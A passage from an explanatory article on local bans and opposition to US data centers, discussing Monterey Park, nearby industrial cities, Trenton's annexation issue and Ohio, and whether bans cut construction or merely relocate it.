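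Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count of affected projects. In its first report, in 2025, it estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Those figures are now old, and opposition has grown a great deal since. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that by August 2026 opposition had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies.

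Such totals can mislead because they may include budgets that developers have announced but not committed, and delayed projects that may still open. A company can also withdraw for several reasons at once, as the Monterey Park developer may have done. Most importantly, a "blocked" project may move to another town, which adds one to the count without reducing the number of data centers in the country.

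### Do bans reduce construction or move it?

There is little direct evidence on whether developers who are refused in one place build the same capacity elsewhere. To find out, a researcher would have to follow developers after a refusal and record whether they did so, how much later and at what cost. Existing counts of votes and blocked projects don't include this information.

After the June vote, Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that Monterey Park would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue "to neighboring areas or other states", according to the Los Angeles Times story in Governing. The coalition had an interest in discouraging other cities from passing similar bans, but the claim is plausible because most data center customers don't need a building in any particular suburb.

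Governing reported that the neighboring cities of Industry, Santa Fe Springs, Vernon and Commerce were already moving to attract data centers and other industry with faster permits and tax incentives. City of Industry and Vernon are mostly industrial and have only about 300 permanent residents each, so a developer there would face few voters.

That could be better for people living near Saturn Street, and perhaps for the region, because a generator yard among warehouses affects fewer homes than one 183 feet from a residential zone. But 16 cities and unincorporated communities surround City of Industry, and their residents have no vote there. Amy Wong of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action said that people across the region "would bear the brunt of pollution and increased utility costs" if City of Industry allowed a data center.

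Wong's group has turned its attention to these cities, which suggests that it also expects developers to look there.

Trenton may provide an early test. The 600 acres for Amazon's project are outside the city, so Trenton needed to annex them, and the charter amendment applies only inside the city limits. If Amazon can get approval, power and water without annexation, it could build on the same land. The ban would then have changed only which local government collects the taxes and sets the rules.

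Local bans are more likely to reduce construction when they cover sites that are hard to replace. A large data center needs a strong connection to the power grid, which can take years to get. A developer that loses a site with good access to power, like the one on Saturn Street, may have to wait for another, even if many other cities would welcome the data center.

Developers already plan fewer and smaller data centers in California than in states such as Virginia and Texas because of its high electricity prices, expensive land and regulation, according to Governing. Ohio's local bans could matter more than Monterey Park's because there are so many of them, and the proposed state amendment would rule out every large site in Ohio.
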